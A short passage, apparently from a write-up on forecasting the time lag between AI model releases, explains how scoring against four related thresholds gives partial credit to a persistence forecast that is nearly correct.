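A persistence forecast of exactly 16 months would be wrong at only one of the four thresholds and would score 0.25. If the best lag turned out to be 16 months, persistence would score 0 and the other forecast 0.086. The four thresholds are related, so they provide less evidence than four independent questions would. But they give partial credit to a nearly correct forecast and make the result depend less on whether a model came out 11 or 13 months after the one it matched.
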